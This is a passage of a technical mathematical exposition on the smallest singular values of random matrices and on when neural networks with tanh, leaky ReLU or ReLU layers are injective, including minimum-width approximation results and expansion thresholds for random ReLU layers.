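They then fix A* and replace the last row X by a Gaussian row Z. The truncated condition depends on the row only through its projections on about √(log n) directions. The central limit theorem makes these projections nearly Gaussian, but the errors in its usual versions shrink only polynomially in n, which is too slow to compare probabilities as small as e^(-cn). Sah and colleagues therefore use Fourier analysis and the fact that v has an exponentially large least common denominator, as in Rudelson and Vershynin's proof. The large denominator means the values of v·X are spread finely enough to behave like a Gaussian even in exponentially short intervals.

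For the Gaussian row, ℓ is independent of χ because the projections of Z onto perpendicular directions are independent. The density of ℓ is nearly constant close to zero, so the probability that |ℓ| ≤ ε n^(-1/2) χ is proportional to ε, with a negligible error. Sah and colleagues use this to write the probability at ε as ε/ε₀ times the probability at ε₀, where ε₀ is a small negative power of n.

At the larger scale ε₀, they run the argument about the last row in reverse. The condition on ℓ now means that the matrix A* with the Gaussian row Z added has σ_min ≤ ε₀ n^(-1/2). Tao and Vu's theorem, which allows different distributions in different rows, gives this event probability about ε₀. Multiplying by ε/ε₀ gives ε. An estimate with only polynomial accuracy therefore determines exponentially small probabilities.

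The proof bounds the o(1) term by a constant times (log n)^(-1/16), which shrinks very slowly. Even if the constant were 1, the bound would be 0.88 at n = 4,096 and would fall below 0.1 only once log n exceeded 10^16.

### The exact constant for random signs

A factor of 1 + o(1) doesn't settle whether the probability is above or below ε. In November 2026, He and Cheng proved the Spielman–Teng conjecture as stated, for every n and every ε ≥ 0. They also found that for large n the probability lies slightly below ε. There is a constant θ > 0 such that for e^(-cn) ≤ ε ≤ n^(-θ),

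P(σ_min ≤ ε n^(-1/2)) ≤ ε(1 − 1/(2n) + O(n^(-1.02))).

The correction 1/(2n) is important for the proof because a bound with the exact constant 1 needs a margin to absorb approximation errors. He and Cheng had to keep every relative error well below 1/n.

They obtain the margin from a geometric calculation at ε = n^(-25). If σ_min is much smaller than the other singular values, the ellipsoid that A makes from the unit sphere is thin and flat, and two nearly flat sheets of its surface pass close to the origin. The average amount of surface near the origin therefore measures how often σ_min is tiny. To compute it, one integrates over all unit vectors v. The contribution of each v is the product of two factors:

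- **How likely Av is to be near zero.** This requires the product of v with every row to be near zero. The rows are independent, so the density is q(v)^n, where q(v) is the density near zero for a single row, after slight smoothing.
- **How much A stretches the surface of the sphere around v.** Among random rows of length at most √n, rows spread uniformly over the sphere of radius √n give the largest average stretch.

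A row of n signs always has length √n, so He and Cheng can compare the sign matrix with one whose rows are uniform on the sphere of radius √n. For the spherical matrix, the density q(v) is the same in every direction, and an exact calculation gives a total of 1 − 5/(4n), up to smaller terms. For signs, q(v) varies slightly with v. Its average is no larger than in the spherical case, but the variation raises the average of its n-th power. The relative variance of q(v) is about 3/(2n³), and the effect on the average n-th power is n²/2 times this, or about 3/(4n). The total for signs is therefore 1 − 5/(4n) + 3/(4n) = 1 − 1/(2n), up to smaller terms.

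This calculation bounds only an average over values of σ_min near one scale. He and Cheng next show that the probability divided by ε is almost constant from ε = e^(-cn) up to n^(-20), varying by order n^(-1.05). The bound at n^(-25) therefore applies to the whole range. A separate argument extends it up to n^(-θ). For larger ε they use Tao and Vu's theorem, choosing θ small enough that the gap of about ε³/3 exceeds the universality error.

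The comparison of row lengths works only for random signs. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared length of a row is n. So if a row is never longer than √n, its length must always be exactly √n. Since the entries are independent, each one must have a constant square, so it is a random sign.

The constant 1 also holds for Gaussian entries, but Sah and colleagues suspect that their factor 1 + o(1) is necessary for subgaussian distributions in general. Their evidence comes from matrices with complex entries, for which Alan Edelman, Alice Guionnet and Sandrine Péché found corrections to the limiting law that depend on the entry distribution.

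The real case already shows differences of this size. For ε = n^(-10), the probability is about ε(1 − 1/(4n)) for Gaussian entries and at most about ε(1 − 1/(2n)) for sign entries. For large n, a sign matrix is therefore slightly less likely than a Gaussian one to be this close to singular, so universality holds for the leading term but not for the correction of order 1/n.

### The theorems at three scales

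The table shows what each theorem gives for the probability that σ_min ≤ ε n^(-1/2) when n is large. The constants c differ from row to row.

| Theorem | ε = 0.1 | ε = n^(-10) | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and Vu | 0.0997 + O(n^(-c)) | O(n^(-c)) | O(n^(-c)) |
| Sah and colleagues | (1 + o(1)) · 0.0997 | (1 + o(1)) n^(-10) | O(e^(-cn)) |
| He and Cheng, signs only | at most 0.1 | at most (1 − 1/(2n) + O(n^(-1.02))) n^(-10) | at most e^(-cn) |

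At ε = 0 the event is that the matrix is singular, and none of the three theorems gives the correct size of its probability. For matrices of random signs, Hu and colleagues proved that this probability is (2 + o(1))n²2^(-n). Gaussian matrices are almost surely invertible, so universality fails at ε = 0.

### Choosing initial weights

For a wide square layer, the shape of the weight distribution has almost no effect on σ_min. Gaussian, truncated Gaussian, uniform and sign weights of equal variance all give nearly the same median σ_min. σ_max is also nearly the same in every case, so the condition numbers have the same limiting distribution, and switching from Gaussian to uniform weights doesn't make the layer easier or harder to invert.

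The same holds for the other small singular values. A layer with sign weights nearly flattens about as many directions as a Gaussian layer does. The theorem of Sah and colleagues extends the comparison to rare draws, such as those where σ_min is a million times smaller than usual.

Universality requires the entries to be independent. The entries of a random orthogonal matrix have variance 1/n, and each is close to Gaussian when n is large, but they depend on one another. The matrix preserves all lengths, so every singular value is 1.

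The theorems also give no explicit guarantee at a particular width. He and Cheng's proof does not determine the constant c or the dimension from which the main argument applies. One step requires n^(θ/2000) to be much larger than log n, with θ at most 1/100, so n must have more than a million digits. For all smaller n, the proof takes c so small that e^(-cn) is at least 1 − 2^(-n²), which makes the bound almost trivial. The true probability that a sign matrix is singular is far smaller.

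Convergence can be slow for some distributions. Suppose each entry is zero with probability 99 per cent and otherwise a random sign, rescaled to variance 1. Tao and Vu's theorem applies to this distribution, so √n σ_min has the usual limit. But at width 768 the matrix is singular at least about half the time, because a row or column is entirely zero. At width 4,096 the expected number of zero rows and columns is about 10⁻¹⁴. The constant in the theorem depends on the 10,000th moment of the entries, which is 10^9,998 for this distribution and 1 for random signs.

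The bound for Gaussian weights is explicit at every width. For other weight distributions, one can compute σ_min numerically for the matrix drawn. In 64-bit arithmetic, rounding errors are far smaller than the typical σ_min of a layer of width 4,096.

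## Square layers with one-to-one activations: an injective network and the functions it cannot represent

A network of square layers is injective on all of ℝⁿ if every weight matrix is invertible and the activation is strictly increasing. Tanh is strictly increasing, and so is leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small constant α, such as 0.01. Each layer is injective because we can undo the activation, subtract the bias and multiply by the inverse of the weight matrix. If two inputs have the same output, undoing the layers from last to first shows that the inputs were equal.

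At initialisation, only a singular weight matrix could stop the network from being injective. If the weights have a joint density, the matrices are almost surely all invertible. The biases can have any values, including zero. If the weights are independent but rounded to a few values, each matrix has a tiny probability of being singular, and the probability that at least one of a hundred layers has a singular matrix is at most a hundred times that for one layer.

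Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, observe that a layer with a one-to-one activation is injective whenever its weight matrix is. The matrix can therefore also be tall, as long as it has full rank, and a random network whose layers never get narrower is almost surely injective.

### How far apart the outputs stay

If the slope of the activation is at least s everywhere, the activation shrinks the difference between two vectors by at most a factor s in each coordinate. A layer therefore keeps two inputs at distance d at least s·σ_min·d apart. For a network f with L square layers, these factors multiply:

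|f(x) − f(y)| ≥ s^L · σ_min(W₁) ⋯ σ_min(W_L) · |x − y|.

For leaky ReLU with α below 1, s = α. The bound is exact for a single layer. Since Wx + b can be any vector, we can choose two inputs that differ along the direction W stretches least and make all its coordinates negative. The layer then multiplies the distance between them by exactly α·σ_min. At width 4,096, with weights of variance 1/n and α = 0.01, the median of α·σ_min is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. For several layers the bound is usually loose, because the least-stretched direction of one layer rarely lines up with that of the next. A later section covers how the margin decays with depth.

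Because tanh flattens out for large inputs, a tanh layer has a positive lower Lipschitz constant only on bounded sets, and even there the constant can be tiny. In a layer of width n = 4,096 with Gaussian weights of variance 1/n and no biases, the rows of W have length about 1. An input of length at most 1 therefore gives values of size at most about 1 before the activation, where the slope of tanh is at least about 0.4. An input of length 64 has coordinates of typical size 1. If it points along a row of W, one value before the activation is about 64, and the slope there is about 10⁻⁵⁵. For most inputs of this length, nearly all the values lie between −2 and 2, where the slope is at least 0.07.

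### Activations and layers that break the proof

If W is square and invertible, every coordinate of Wx + b is negative on some region of inputs, and ReLU sends that whole region to zero. A square ReLU layer is therefore never injective on ℝⁿ. The next section works out how much wider a random ReLU layer must be to be injective.

GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU that are common in transformers, fall before they rise. SiLU, defined as x/(1 + e^(−x)), takes the same value, about −0.269, at −1 and at a second point near −1.6. Take two vectors that differ only in their first coordinate, which is −1 in one and that second point in the other. If W is invertible, some pair of inputs produces these vectors before the activation, and the layer maps both inputs to the same output. So no square SiLU layer is injective on ℝⁿ, whatever its weights.

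Skip connections can also cause collisions. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, use the identity

x + 2 ReLU(−x) = |x|

to show that a residual block can fold space in half, even though ReLU itself never decreases.

A network that is injective on ℝⁿ can't have a layer with fewer than n units. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from ℝⁿ to a space of lower dimension maps some pair of opposite points on the unit sphere to the same value. For n = 2, this holds because, for any continuous real-valued function g, g(x) − g(−x) changes sign as x moves halfway round the unit circle, so it must be zero somewhere on the way.

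### Layers as homeomorphisms

A homeomorphism is a one-to-one continuous map whose inverse is also continuous. Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, explained that a square tanh layer with an invertible weight matrix W is a homeomorphism onto its range, because multiplying by W, adding the bias b and applying tanh all have continuous inverses. The same is true of any stack of such layers, so the network can stretch and squeeze space but can't tear or fold it.

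Olah also described how to apply a layer as a continuous deformation that never merges two points. If W has positive determinant, a continuous path of invertible matrices leads from the identity to W. If the determinant is negative, swapping two hidden units makes it positive. One can then add the bias gradually, and replace x by (1 − t)x + t·tanh(x) as t goes from 0 to 1. This function is strictly increasing for every t.

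The range depends on the activation. Leaky ReLU takes every real value, so a network of square leaky ReLU layers maps ℝⁿ onto ℝⁿ, and one can compute its inverse layer by layer. *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width* (2024) uses this property to build invertible networks. The outputs of a single tanh layer fill the open cube (−1, 1)ⁿ. The next layer receives only points from this cube, so its outputs fill only part of it. For example, with one unit per layer, weights of 1 and no biases, the second layer outputs tanh(tanh(x)), which always lies between −0.77 and 0.77.

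### A disc inside a ring

Olah gave an example of two classes of points in the plane that such a network can't separate. The first class is a disc of radius 1/3 around the origin, and the second is a ring around it with inner radius 2/3 and outer radius 1. The network has two units in every hidden layer and must separate the classes with a straight line after the last one. Olah argued that no such network classifies every point correctly, however many layers it has.

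To prove the result for one-to-one activations, let C be a circle inside the ring, centred at the origin, and let h be a homeomorphism from the plane onto its range. Then h sends the inside of C to a bounded open region that contains h(0) and has h(C) as its boundary. Because the region is bounded, every ray from h(0) must leave it, and so meets h(C).

- **All weight matrices are invertible.** Let h be the map computed by all the hidden layers. The point h(0) lies on one side of the dividing line. Follow the ray from h(0) that points directly away from the line. It stays on the same side and meets h(C), so some point of the ring is on the same side as the centre of the disc.
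- **Some weight matrix is singular.** Take the first such matrix, and let h be the map computed by the layers before it. The matrix sends some nonzero vector v to zero, so it gives the same result everywhere on the line through h(0) in the direction of v. This line meets h(C), so the network merges the centre of the disc with a point of the ring.

A hidden layer with one unit falls under the second case, since we can add a second unit with zero weights without changing the network's output. The same proof works for a ball inside a shell in ℝⁿ and hidden layers of width n.

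Ren and Lim extended the result to linked sets, such as two interlocking rings in three dimensions. No network with three units per layer and a continuous activation that never decreases can separate the rings with a plane. They trained networks of width 3 from 30 random starting points at each depth. The ReLU networks never classified more than 92.8 per cent of the test points correctly, while the best GELU networks reached 100 per cent because GELU can fold space.

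On the disc and ring, Olah's network with two hidden units reached about 80 per cent accuracy. Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, trained a network with six hidden layers of two units. Its decision boundary curved most of the way around the disc but left a narrow neck that it couldn't close. A network with one hidden layer of three units easily learned a closed loop.

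One can write down a solution with three units by hand. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another. Apply leaky ReLU to the three products u_i·x, without biases, and add the results. Since the three vectors sum to zero, the total is

((1 − α)/2) · (|u₁·x| + |u₂·x| + |u₃·x|).

The sum of absolute values lies between √3|x| and 2|x|. It is therefore at most 0.67 on the disc and at least 1.15 on the ring, so a threshold between these values separates the classes. The 3 × 2 weight matrix has full rank, so this hidden layer is still injective on the plane.

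### Functions that narrow networks cannot approximate

A level set of a function is the set of inputs at which it takes one particular value. Johnson proved that networks with n ≥ 2 inputs, one output and at most n units in every hidden layer can't, at any depth, uniformly approximate a function that has a level set with a bounded connected piece. The theorem requires the activation to be uniformly continuous and a uniform limit of continuous one-to-one functions, as tanh, ReLU and leaky ReLU are. Here and below, to approximate a function uniformly means to make the largest error on any given bounded region as small as we like. *Minimum Width of Leaky-ReLU Neural Networks for Uniform Universal Approximation* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of |x|², whose level sets are spheres.

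The core of the proof is the case of invertible weights and one-to-one activations. The hidden layers then compute a homeomorphism h from ℝⁿ onto an open set, and the output is a linear function of h(x). Unless the output is constant, each level set consists of the inputs that h maps into one hyperplane, so h maps each connected piece of the level set onto an open subset of that hyperplane. Each piece is closed, so if it were also bounded, its image would be closed and bounded too. But no nonempty subset of a hyperplane is open, closed and bounded. Every piece of every level set is therefore unbounded.

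It follows that no network of this kind, however deep, has a smaller maximum error in approximating |x|² on the unit ball than the constant function 1/2. Let f be the function computed by such a network. The connected piece of its level set that contains the origin is unbounded, so it crosses the unit sphere at some point z, and f(z) = f(0). Since |x|² is 1 at z and 0 at the origin, f must be wrong by at least 1/2 at one of these points. The constant function 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2 on the ball.

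### From invertible weights to all weights

Randomly drawn weight matrices are almost surely invertible, but a trained network could have singular weight matrices, and ReLU is not one-to-one. Johnson handled these cases by approximating the network with one that the proof already covers.

- If a hidden layer has fewer than n units, add units with zero weights until it has n.
- If a weight matrix W is then singular, replace it by an invertible matrix close to it. Chu and Weinkove (2026), in *The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space*, use W + tI for a small number t. The determinant of W + tI is a polynomial of degree n in t, so at most n values of t fail.
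- If the activation is ReLU, replace its flat part by arctan(x)/k for a large number k. The new activation is strictly increasing and differs from ReLU by less than 1.6/k.

On a bounded set of inputs, these replacements can change the output by as little as we like, because a composition of continuous functions changes little when each function changes little. Suppose a network of width n approximated |x|² on the unit ball with a largest error below 1/2. A sufficiently close network with invertible weights and a one-to-one activation would then also have an error below 1/2, which is impossible. The largest error is therefore at least 1/2 for every choice of weights, and this also holds for ReLU.

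This argument extends lower bounds on the error to singular weights, but not injectivity. For example, the zero matrix is a limit of invertible matrices. Other exact properties can also fail in the limit, including one about the shape of a classifier's decision regions.

### Connected decision regions

A classifier with one output per class assigns each input to the class with the largest output. The decision region of a class is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to it. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, found conditions under which every decision region is connected, so that a continuous path within the region joins any two of its points. The conditions are:

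- No hidden layer is wider than the layer before it, starting from the input.
- Every hidden weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows.
- The activation is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value, as leaky ReLU does.

At initialisation, a leaky ReLU classifier with square hidden layers almost surely has only connected decision regions. In the space of last-hidden-layer activations, the points assigned to a given class form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex and therefore connected. The hidden layers almost surely define a homeomorphism from ℝⁿ onto ℝⁿ, so the decision region in input space is the image of this convex set under the continuous inverse, and continuous maps preserve connectedness.

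In an example by Nguyen and colleagues, a singular weight matrix produces a disconnected region. The hidden units are L(x₁ − 1) and L(−x₁ − 1), where L is the leaky ReLU with slope α for negative inputs. The first class's score is the sum of the units, and the second class's score is always −2α. The weight matrix is singular because neither unit depends on x₂. The first class scores higher for x₁ < −1 and for x₁ > 1, and the scores are equal in between. Changing the second unit to L(−x₁ − 1 + δx₂) for a tiny δ > 0 makes the matrix invertible. The first class then also scores higher in the middle strip wherever x₂ is positive, which joins the two pieces. Just above the x₁-axis, its lead in the strip is only αδx₂, which vanishes as δ tends to zero, so a sequence of connected regions can have a disconnected limit.

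Nguyen and colleagues also constructed a ReLU network with two units per layer and invertible weights that has a disconnected decision region. They proved the theorem for tanh networks with one hidden layer, but left open whether it holds for deeper ones. It does not, as a small example shows. Let the first hidden layer compute h₁ = tanh(x₁) and h₂ = tanh(x₂), and let the second apply tanh to

z₁ = 1.5(h₁ + h₂) − 3 and z₂ = 1.5(h₁ − h₂) − 3.

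Both weight matrices are invertible. Let the first class have score tanh(z₁) + tanh(z₂) and the second class have score −1.5. If x₂ = 0, then z₁ and z₂ are equal and below −1.5, so the first score is below −1.8 and the network predicts the second class. But at (3, 3) and (3, −3) the first score is about −1.01, so the network predicts the first class. The first class's region therefore has points on both sides of the x₁-axis but none on it. The proof for leaky ReLU fails here because the outputs of two tanh layers don't fill the plane and need not form a convex set.

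A connected region can force a classifier to make mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this with rotated copies of a single image of the digit 1. Rotations of up to 5 degrees formed the red class, and rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the blue class. They trained a leaky ReLU network with one hidden layer of 784 units, the same as the number of pixels. The network classified every training image correctly and its weight matrices had full rank, so its blue region had to be connected, even though the red images lie between the two groups of blue ones. The researchers found a path between two blue images tilted in opposite directions. The path passed through a slightly altered red image that the network mistook for a blue one. The network confidently classified every image sampled along the path as blue, including many that looked like red ones.

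### Largest error and average error

These obstructions concern the largest error, and the average error can still be small. Cai (2022), in *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation*, proved that for n ≥ 2, leaky ReLU networks of width n can approximate any continuous map from a bounded region of ℝⁿ to ℝⁿ with an arbitrarily small average error. The proof approximates the continuous map on average by a smooth invertible map, the invertible map by the flow of a differential equation, and the flow by a narrow leaky ReLU network. In the disc-and-ring example, a network of width 2 can't completely close the neck through the ring, but it can make the neck so narrow that almost no points fall in it.

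A finite training set imposes an even weaker requirement. *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions* (2025) notes that the width needed to fit any finite data set doesn't depend on the input dimension. One reason is that a random projection onto a line almost surely keeps finitely many points distinct, so the rest of the network only has to fit a function of one variable.

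### How much extra width is enough

One extra dimension removes the obstruction for functions with a single output. For any continuous function f on ℝⁿ, the map on ℝⁿ⁺¹ that sends (x, t) to (x, t + f(x)) is one-to-one, because subtracting f(x) from the last coordinate undoes it. It sends (x, 0) to (x, f(x)), so the last coordinate of the result is f(x). For f(x) = |x|², the map bends the flat sheet t = 0 into a bowl, and horizontal planes cut the bowl in closed curves or spheres.

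Li and colleagues proved that leaky ReLU networks of width N can approximate every smooth map of ℝᴺ that has a smooth inverse and preserves orientation, meaning that it doesn't turn space into its mirror image. The map above is of this kind if f is smooth, and smooth functions can approximate any continuous f. Together with Johnson's lower bound, this makes n + 1 the minimum width for uniformly approximating continuous functions with one output. Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke had earlier proved the same minimum for ReLU.

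With m outputs, the same construction needs m extra dimensions, so width n + m is always enough. Yang, Zhou and Zhou proved in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (2025) that the minimum width lies between n + 1 and n + m for leaky ReLU and several smooth activations, including softplus. The exact value is known only for some dimensions. Geonho Hwang proved that it is 4 for maps from the plane to the plane. His proof uses a map that wraps the unit circle twice around itself, as squaring a complex number does. If a network of width 3 approximated this map closely, a small adjustment would make its hidden layers injective. They would then send a closed loop in the plane to a closed curve that winds twice around a cylinder without crossing itself, which is impossible.

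In October 2026, Chu and Weinkove extended this argument to higher dimensions with the help of ChatGPT. They replaced the double loop with a map from the unit sphere of ℝⁿ to ℝⁿ that gives opposite points the same value and has no creases. Such a map exists only for n = 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. For these n and m ≤ n, the minimum width of ReLU and leaky ReLU networks is exactly n + m. Chu and Weinkove don't expect this to hold for every n and every m ≤ n, but they have no counterexample.

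For leaky ReLU networks on a bounded region, the known values include these:

| Maps to approximate | Error | Minimum width |
|---|---|---|
| ℝⁿ to ℝ | largest | n + 1 |
| ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, with n = 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and m ≤ n | largest | n + m |
| ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ | average | the largest of n, m and 2 |

### Injective networks with more outputs than inputs

In the networks of minimum width, only the hidden layers need to be injective, and the final linear readout can still map different inputs to the same output. If the whole network has to be injective, one output is not enough to approximate every continuous function, even of one variable. A continuous injective function on an interval always increases or always decreases. It must therefore differ from sin x by at least 1/2 somewhere between −π and π, since sin x climbs from −1 to 1 and then falls back to 0.

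Two additional outputs solve this problem. To approximate the map from x to (0, 0, sin x), Puthawala and colleagues take a network f close to sin x and use

(c·ReLU(x), c·ReLU(−x), f(x))

with a small constant c > 0. The first two outputs determine x, so the whole map is injective, and they are small enough to have little effect on the error. More generally, Puthawala and colleagues proved that if m ≥ 2n + 1, injective ReLU networks can uniformly approximate every continuous map from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, including maps that are not injective themselves. The theorem also holds for leaky ReLU.

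The proof first approximates the target by an ordinary network F, and then uses the map from x to (x, F(x)), which is injective because it includes a copy of x. To reduce this map's n + m outputs to m, the proof applies a matrix close to the one that drops x. Almost every such matrix keeps the map injective, whereas dropping x exactly would leave F, which may not be injective.

A ReLU network divides ℝⁿ into finitely many pieces and is affine on each. For any two pieces, the differences between their outputs lie in a subspace of dimension at most 2n + 1. A random matrix with at least 2n + 1 rows and a joint density almost surely sends no nonzero vector in this subspace to zero. Although there are uncountably many pairs of inputs, there are only finitely many pairs of pieces, so the matrix almost surely maps distinct outputs to distinct vectors.

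The same count applies to random networks that widen and then narrow. A layer with 10n inputs and 2n + 1 outputs can't be injective on its whole input space, but the hidden states that reach it from an injective leaky ReLU network form only an n-dimensional set. A random weight matrix is almost surely injective on that set. A leaky ReLU network with independent weights drawn from densities is therefore almost surely injective on ℝⁿ if every layer has at least 2n + 1 units, whatever the order of the widths.

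## A random ReLU layer: how much wider than its input it must be

A square ReLU layer is never injective on ℝⁿ, because even with an invertible weight matrix W it sends a region of inputs to zero. Without biases, this region is the cone of inputs x for which every coordinate of Wx is negative. If the rows of W are independent and each has a density symmetric about zero, the n coordinates of Wx are independently positive or negative with equal probability. A given nonzero input therefore lies in the cone with probability 2^(-n).

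Most inputs outside the cone collide with others too. Typically about n/2 coordinates of Wx are positive. If x moves a short distance perpendicular to the corresponding rows of W, those coordinates don't change and the others stay negative, so the output stays the same. The output determines x only if all n coordinates are positive, which also has probability 2^(-n). However, two inputs fixed in advance are unlikely to collide. For perpendicular inputs and Gaussian weights, the probability is 4^(-n), because every row must have a negative inner product with both inputs.

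### The criterion for injectivity

A row w of W is active at x if w·x ≥ 0. Puthawala and colleagues proved that the map from x to ReLU(Wx) is injective on ℝⁿ exactly when, at every x, the active rows span ℝⁿ.

- **If the active rows at some x don't span, there is a collision.** Some nonzero r is perpendicular to all of them. The other rows have strictly negative products with x, and these stay negative at x + εr for small ε. So x and x + εr have the same output.
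- **If the active rows always span, there is none.** Suppose x and y have the same output, and let z be their midpoint. If w·z > 0, at least one of w·x and w·y is positive, so both are, and they are equal. If w·z = 0, both must be zero, since otherwise one would be positive and the other negative. So x and y have the same product with every row active at z. These rows span ℝⁿ, so x = y.

Rows with w·x = 0 must count as active. The layer with outputs ReLU(x_i) and ReLU(−x_i) for every i is injective, because their difference is x_i. But at x = (1, 0, …, 0) only one row has a positive product with x.

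The active rows must also span the input space at every x, and checking only the inputs of interest can give the wrong answer. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, give an example with three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another, one pointing straight up. At (1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, √3/2), two rows are active and span the plane, yet the layer maps both points to (√3/2, 0, 0). Halfway between them, only one row is active.

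If the weights have a joint density, counting active rows is enough to decide whether the layer is injective. Any n rows almost surely form an invertible matrix, and there are finitely many ways to choose them, so almost surely all these matrices are invertible. The layer is then injective exactly when every nonzero input has at least n active rows. Products equal to zero no longer matter, because a small change in x can make them all negative. Counting isn't enough for random signs, because about half the rows of a sign matrix have equal first and second entries, and these rows can't span ℝⁿ however many there are.

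### At least twice as wide

Let the layer have m outputs, and choose an x that is not perpendicular to any row. Each row is then active at exactly one of x and −x. Injectivity requires at least n active rows at each of these inputs, so m ≥ 2n.

Puthawala and colleagues showed that a layer with exactly 2n outputs is injective only if its rows are n linearly independent vectors together with a negative multiple of each. Independent random rows almost surely contain no such opposite pairs, so for n ≥ 2 a random layer with an expansion ratio of 2 is almost surely not injective.

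An engineer can impose the pairing. Puthawala and colleagues did this in a network that generates face images, and trained a second network to recover that network's input from the image. On two data sets, the squared distance between the distributions of recovered and true inputs fell by about half. By one common measure, image quality improved on one data set and got worse on the other.

### A typical input and the worst input

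For an input chosen before the weights, the number of active rows is distributed like the number of heads in m fair coin tosses, so it is close to m/2. If m/n is fixed above 2, such an input therefore has at least n active rows with high probability when n is large. At n = 4,096 and m/n = 2.1, the chance of having fewer than n active rows is about 5 in a million.

Injectivity on ℝⁿ also covers inputs that depend on the weights. Let the weights be Gaussian, and take x to be minus the average of the rows. Each row contributes to the average and so tends to point away from x. Puthawala and colleagues calculated that, for large n and m = cn, a row is active at this x with probability P(Z > 1/√c), where Z is a standard Gaussian. At c = 2.1 that leaves only about 0.51n active rows. The number stays below n until c reaches about 3.4, so below this ratio the layer is almost certainly not injective.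 (Their main theorem rounds the value down to 3.3.)

A different choice of x does slightly better. By a theorem of Thomas Cover, the probability that k random Gaussian vectors in ℝⁿ all lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin equals the probability that k − 1 fair coin tosses give fewer than n heads. For k slightly below 2n, this probability is close to 1, so we can almost always choose an x, using only the first k rows, that makes all k of them inactive. The remaining rows are independent of x, so about half of them, or about (m − 2n)/2, are active. This is less than n whenever m/n is below 4.

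### How wide is enough

Proving that a wide layer is injective means ruling out every input x with fewer than n active rows. For such an x, at least m − n + 1 rows lie on one side of a hyperplane. Cover's formula gives the probability of this for one set of m − n + 1 rows. Puthawala and colleagues multiplied that probability by the number of such sets and found that the product tends to zero when m/n is at least 10.5. Daniel Paleka and Charles Clum later lowered this threshold to 9.091.

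The same authors, with Afonso Bandeira and Dustin Mixon, studied the problem in the output space ℝᵐ. The vectors Wx form a random n-dimensional subspace, and the vectors with fewer than n positive coordinates form a cone. The layer is injective exactly when the subspace meets this cone only at zero. The cone isn't convex, so the known sharp theorems about random subspaces and convex cones don't apply. The authors instead replaced the probability of a nonzero intersection with the intersection's average Euler characteristic, a signed count of its pieces and holes. This average has an exact formula, and the heuristic gave a threshold of about 8.34.

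Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, refuted that value by proving that the layer is injective with high probability when it is more than 7.65 times as wide as its input. One of their two proofs uses a theorem of Yehoram Gordon. Let g be a vector of m independent standard Gaussians. By Gordon's theorem, a random n-dimensional subspace misses a cone with high probability if the largest value of g·z, over unit vectors z in the cone, is on average clearly below √(m − n).

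To maximise g·z here, keep the negative coordinates of g and its n − 1 largest positive ones, set the rest to zero and rescale to length 1. Then g·z is the length of g after this truncation. Let t be the cut-off, so that a fraction n/m of all coordinates exceed t. The full vector has squared length about m, so the condition holds if the deleted coordinates, those between 0 and t, have squares that add up to more than n. If p is the standard Gaussian density, this means

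∫₀ᵗ s² p(s) ds > n/m = ∫ₜ^∞ p(s) ds.

The two sides are equal at t ≈ 1.12, where n/m ≈ 0.131 and the expansion ratio is about 7.65.

Maillard and colleagues used statistical physics to predict the exact threshold. They treat the number of positive coordinates of Wx as the energy of a point x on the unit sphere, a model physicists call the spherical perceptron. The layer is injective when the lowest energy is at least n. To study the lowest energy, they give each x the weight exp(−β · energy) and average this weight over the sphere. As β grows, the points of lowest energy dominate the average.

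The calculation uses the replica method, which is not rigorous. Its simplest version assumes that two points drawn independently according to these weights always have nearly the same dot product. This again gives 7.65, but the assumption fails a stability test at large β. Giorgio Parisi's full version allows a range of dot products and puts the threshold between 6.6979 and 6.6982. A less demanding calculation, also not rigorous, gives a lower bound of 5.32. Maillard and colleagues argue that the quantity behind these predictions is the same for any layer whose weights are independent with mean 0, variance 1 and bounded third moments, so uniform weights should have the same threshold.

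The error in the earlier estimate may come from rare matrices for which the intersection's Euler characteristic is very large. These could explain why, at width ratios between 7.65 and 8.34, the average Euler characteristic is exponentially large even though the intersection is usually empty.

Stojnic (2024), in *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates*, obtained nearly the same number with a different method, random duality theory, which is based on comparing Gaussian processes. He refined it in successive levels, and by the third the corrections were at most about 0.1 per cent. The resulting upper bound on the threshold is 6.7004.

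| Expansion ratio | Claim for a Gaussian layer with large n | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not injective below this, for any weights | Puthawala and colleagues | proved |
| 3.4 | not injective below this | Puthawala and colleagues | proved |
| 4 | not injective below this | Cover's theorem, as above | proved |
| 5.32 | not injective below this | Maillard and colleagues | predicted |
| 6.698 | exact threshold | Maillard and colleagues | predicted |
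| 6.7004 | injective above this | Stojnic | numerical upper bound |
| 7.65 | injective above this | Maillard and colleagues | proved |
| 8.34 | exact threshold | Paleka, Clum and co-authors | refuted |
| 9.091 | injective above this | Paleka and Clum | proved |
| 10.5 | injective above this | Puthawala and colleagues | proved |

### Several layers

A deep network is injective if every layer is injective on its whole input space. With a ratio of 6.7 at every layer, four layers would make the output about 2,000 times as wide as the input. But each later layer only has to be injective on the outputs of the layers before it. For example, applying ReLU a second time changes nothing, so a square second layer with the identity as its weight matrix loses no information, although it isn't injective on ℝᵐ.

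*Deep ReLU networks* (Stojnic, 2024) uses this to bound the widths that random layers need. As in the earlier argument about pairs of pieces, the difference between two outputs of the first layer lies in one of finitely many subspaces, which have dimension at most 2n if there are no biases. If at least 2n units of the second layer are active at every input, the values of the active units almost surely determine the first layer's output, and hence the input.

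| Layers | Output width divided by n (upper bound) | Expansion ratio of the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7004 | 6.7004 |
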